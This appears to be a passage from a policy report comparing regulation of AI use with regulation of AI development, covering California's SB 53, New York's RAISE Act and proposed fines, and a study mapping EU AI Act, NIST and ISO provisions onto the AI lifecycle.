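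Rules on use also go out of date more slowly. A legislator who writes a detailed training standard has to guess which methods developers will use in a few years, while fraud and negligent medical care can be recognised whatever technology is involved. People who want to regulate use can add that much of the necessary law already exists, since fraud is a crime whether or not someone uses a chatbot to commit it.

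But a law on use depends on users obeying it, and some dangerous users will not. Criminals who want to make a biological weapon already face the most severe penalties, so another offence would do little to deter them. With an open-weight model, the developer may be the last organisation that can prevent the harm, and it is much easier to find than the criminal. The break-ins of 2026 are another reason to regulate development, because they involved no customers whose use a law could have restricted.

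The two sides are partly arguing about different harms. Rules on use suit cases where authorities can identify whoever is responsible and the damage is limited enough for penalties and compensation to work afterwards, such as those involving a hospital or an employer with a recruitment tool. Rules on development are more valuable where one failure could be catastrophic or where no lawful user stands between the model and the victim. But they depend on developers or regulators recognising dangers early, and tests before release often miss them.

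California's next law, SB 53, dropped many of SB 1047's stricter duties. ZwillGen reports that it omits the earlier bill's pre-training safety requirements and draws heavily on an expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, although it still selects large models by computing power. This suggests that the stricter duties had been a bigger obstacle than the decision to regulate developers.

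New York and Illinois also chose transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. John Bailey defends this choice in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A company can update its framework when it discovers a new danger, while a legislature may need years to amend a standard.

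This approach is weak because the company writes the promises it has to keep. It could publish a vague framework, follow it exactly and still take too little care. Someone with enough knowledge also has to read the framework. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help New York's regulator review the frameworks. Illinois will require independent audits, although a compliance audit mainly shows whether a company follows its own rules.

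Penalties may also be too small to matter. New York's law allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The strictest duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. A company at that level earns about $1.4 million a day, so the first fine would be less than a day's revenue. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a bill, RAISE Act 2.0, that would impose these fines for every day of a violation. A repeat violation lasting 30 days could then cost that company $90 million, or 18% of its annual revenue.

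The bill would also require yearly outside safety audits and quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out. It would extend the law to any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. Developers can stay below a computing threshold by splitting work among several models, but this would be less effective against a spending threshold. If New York adopts the bill, its law will cover much more of the development stage, but as of December 2026 the bill is only a proposal.

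### Early decisions and later evidence

Mapping legal duties onto the AI lifecycle can show what they require at each stage and when they begin. Batzolis and colleagues did this with the EU's AI Act, NIST's voluntary risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in organisations. They assigned 33 provisions to the stage where the regulated activity takes place, then separated provisions that shape decisions, such as which data to collect, from those that produce evidence, such as logs and incident reports.

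Eleven provisions concerned data and model development, and Batzolis and colleagues classified ten of them as provisions that shape decisions. The other 22 concerned the step from development to distribution or later stages, and all 22 produced evidence. The decisions that are hardest to reverse thus come early, while most of the evidence a regulator can inspect comes later. Batzolis and colleagues conclude that an organisation could meet every later requirement even if nobody outside it had verified its early choices.

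They also identify three points where responsibility changes hands:

1. The data team gives the model developers its records of where data came from and what biases it found. No outside body checks that these records are complete.
2. The developers give the finished model and its documents to the people who distribute it. The AI Act's legal roles take effect at this point, and missing records are hard to recreate.
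3. The provider passes the main responsibility to the deployer, who must supervise the system but usually cannot see how the provider made it.

A fault can pass through all three. If the data team forgets to record that its medical letters came from one region, the developers may not test the model on letters from elsewhere. The finished model's documentation will then look complete, and a hospital in another region will have no reason to suspect a problem.

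Batzolis and colleagues call their mapping interpretive and accept that others might place some provisions differently. Their count is also slightly inconsistent. Two of the early provisions are the AI Act's duties to summarise training data and to conduct adversarial tests on general-purpose models with systemic risk, but elsewhere the paper says that the Act's duties for general-purpose models produce evidence and do not shape decisions. On that reading, at most nine of the 11 early provisions shape decisions, though the general pattern still holds.

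Legal coverage of the early stages is weaker than the count suggests, because only four of the early provisions come from the AI Act. The others come from NIST and ISO frameworks, which are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them. Two of the four AI Act provisions, on data quality and risk management, belong to the postponed rules for high-risk systems. The remaining two require training-data summaries and adversarial tests, which produce evidence rather than shape early decisions. On this mapping, no EU provision that shapes early decisions is both binding and in force in December 2026.

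A requirement to produce evidence can still influence decisions. A developer that knows it must publish a summary of its training data may avoid sources it would be embarrassed to name. The EU's ban on nudifiers goes further because a company has to build reasonable safeguards into an image generator before selling it, and some of that work happens in training. The count therefore makes the line between shaping decisions and producing evidence look sharper than it is.

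Batzolis and colleagues want to extend outside assessment to the early stages, so that the choice of data or alignment method is checked before development continues. This would be most useful for models that stay inside the company, because a developer that doesn't plan to sell a model has no later inspection to prepare for. Making developers wait for approval at every step would be expensive, but a regulator could limit the cost by requiring checks only before the largest training runs and before staff give a new model access to real accounts and tools.
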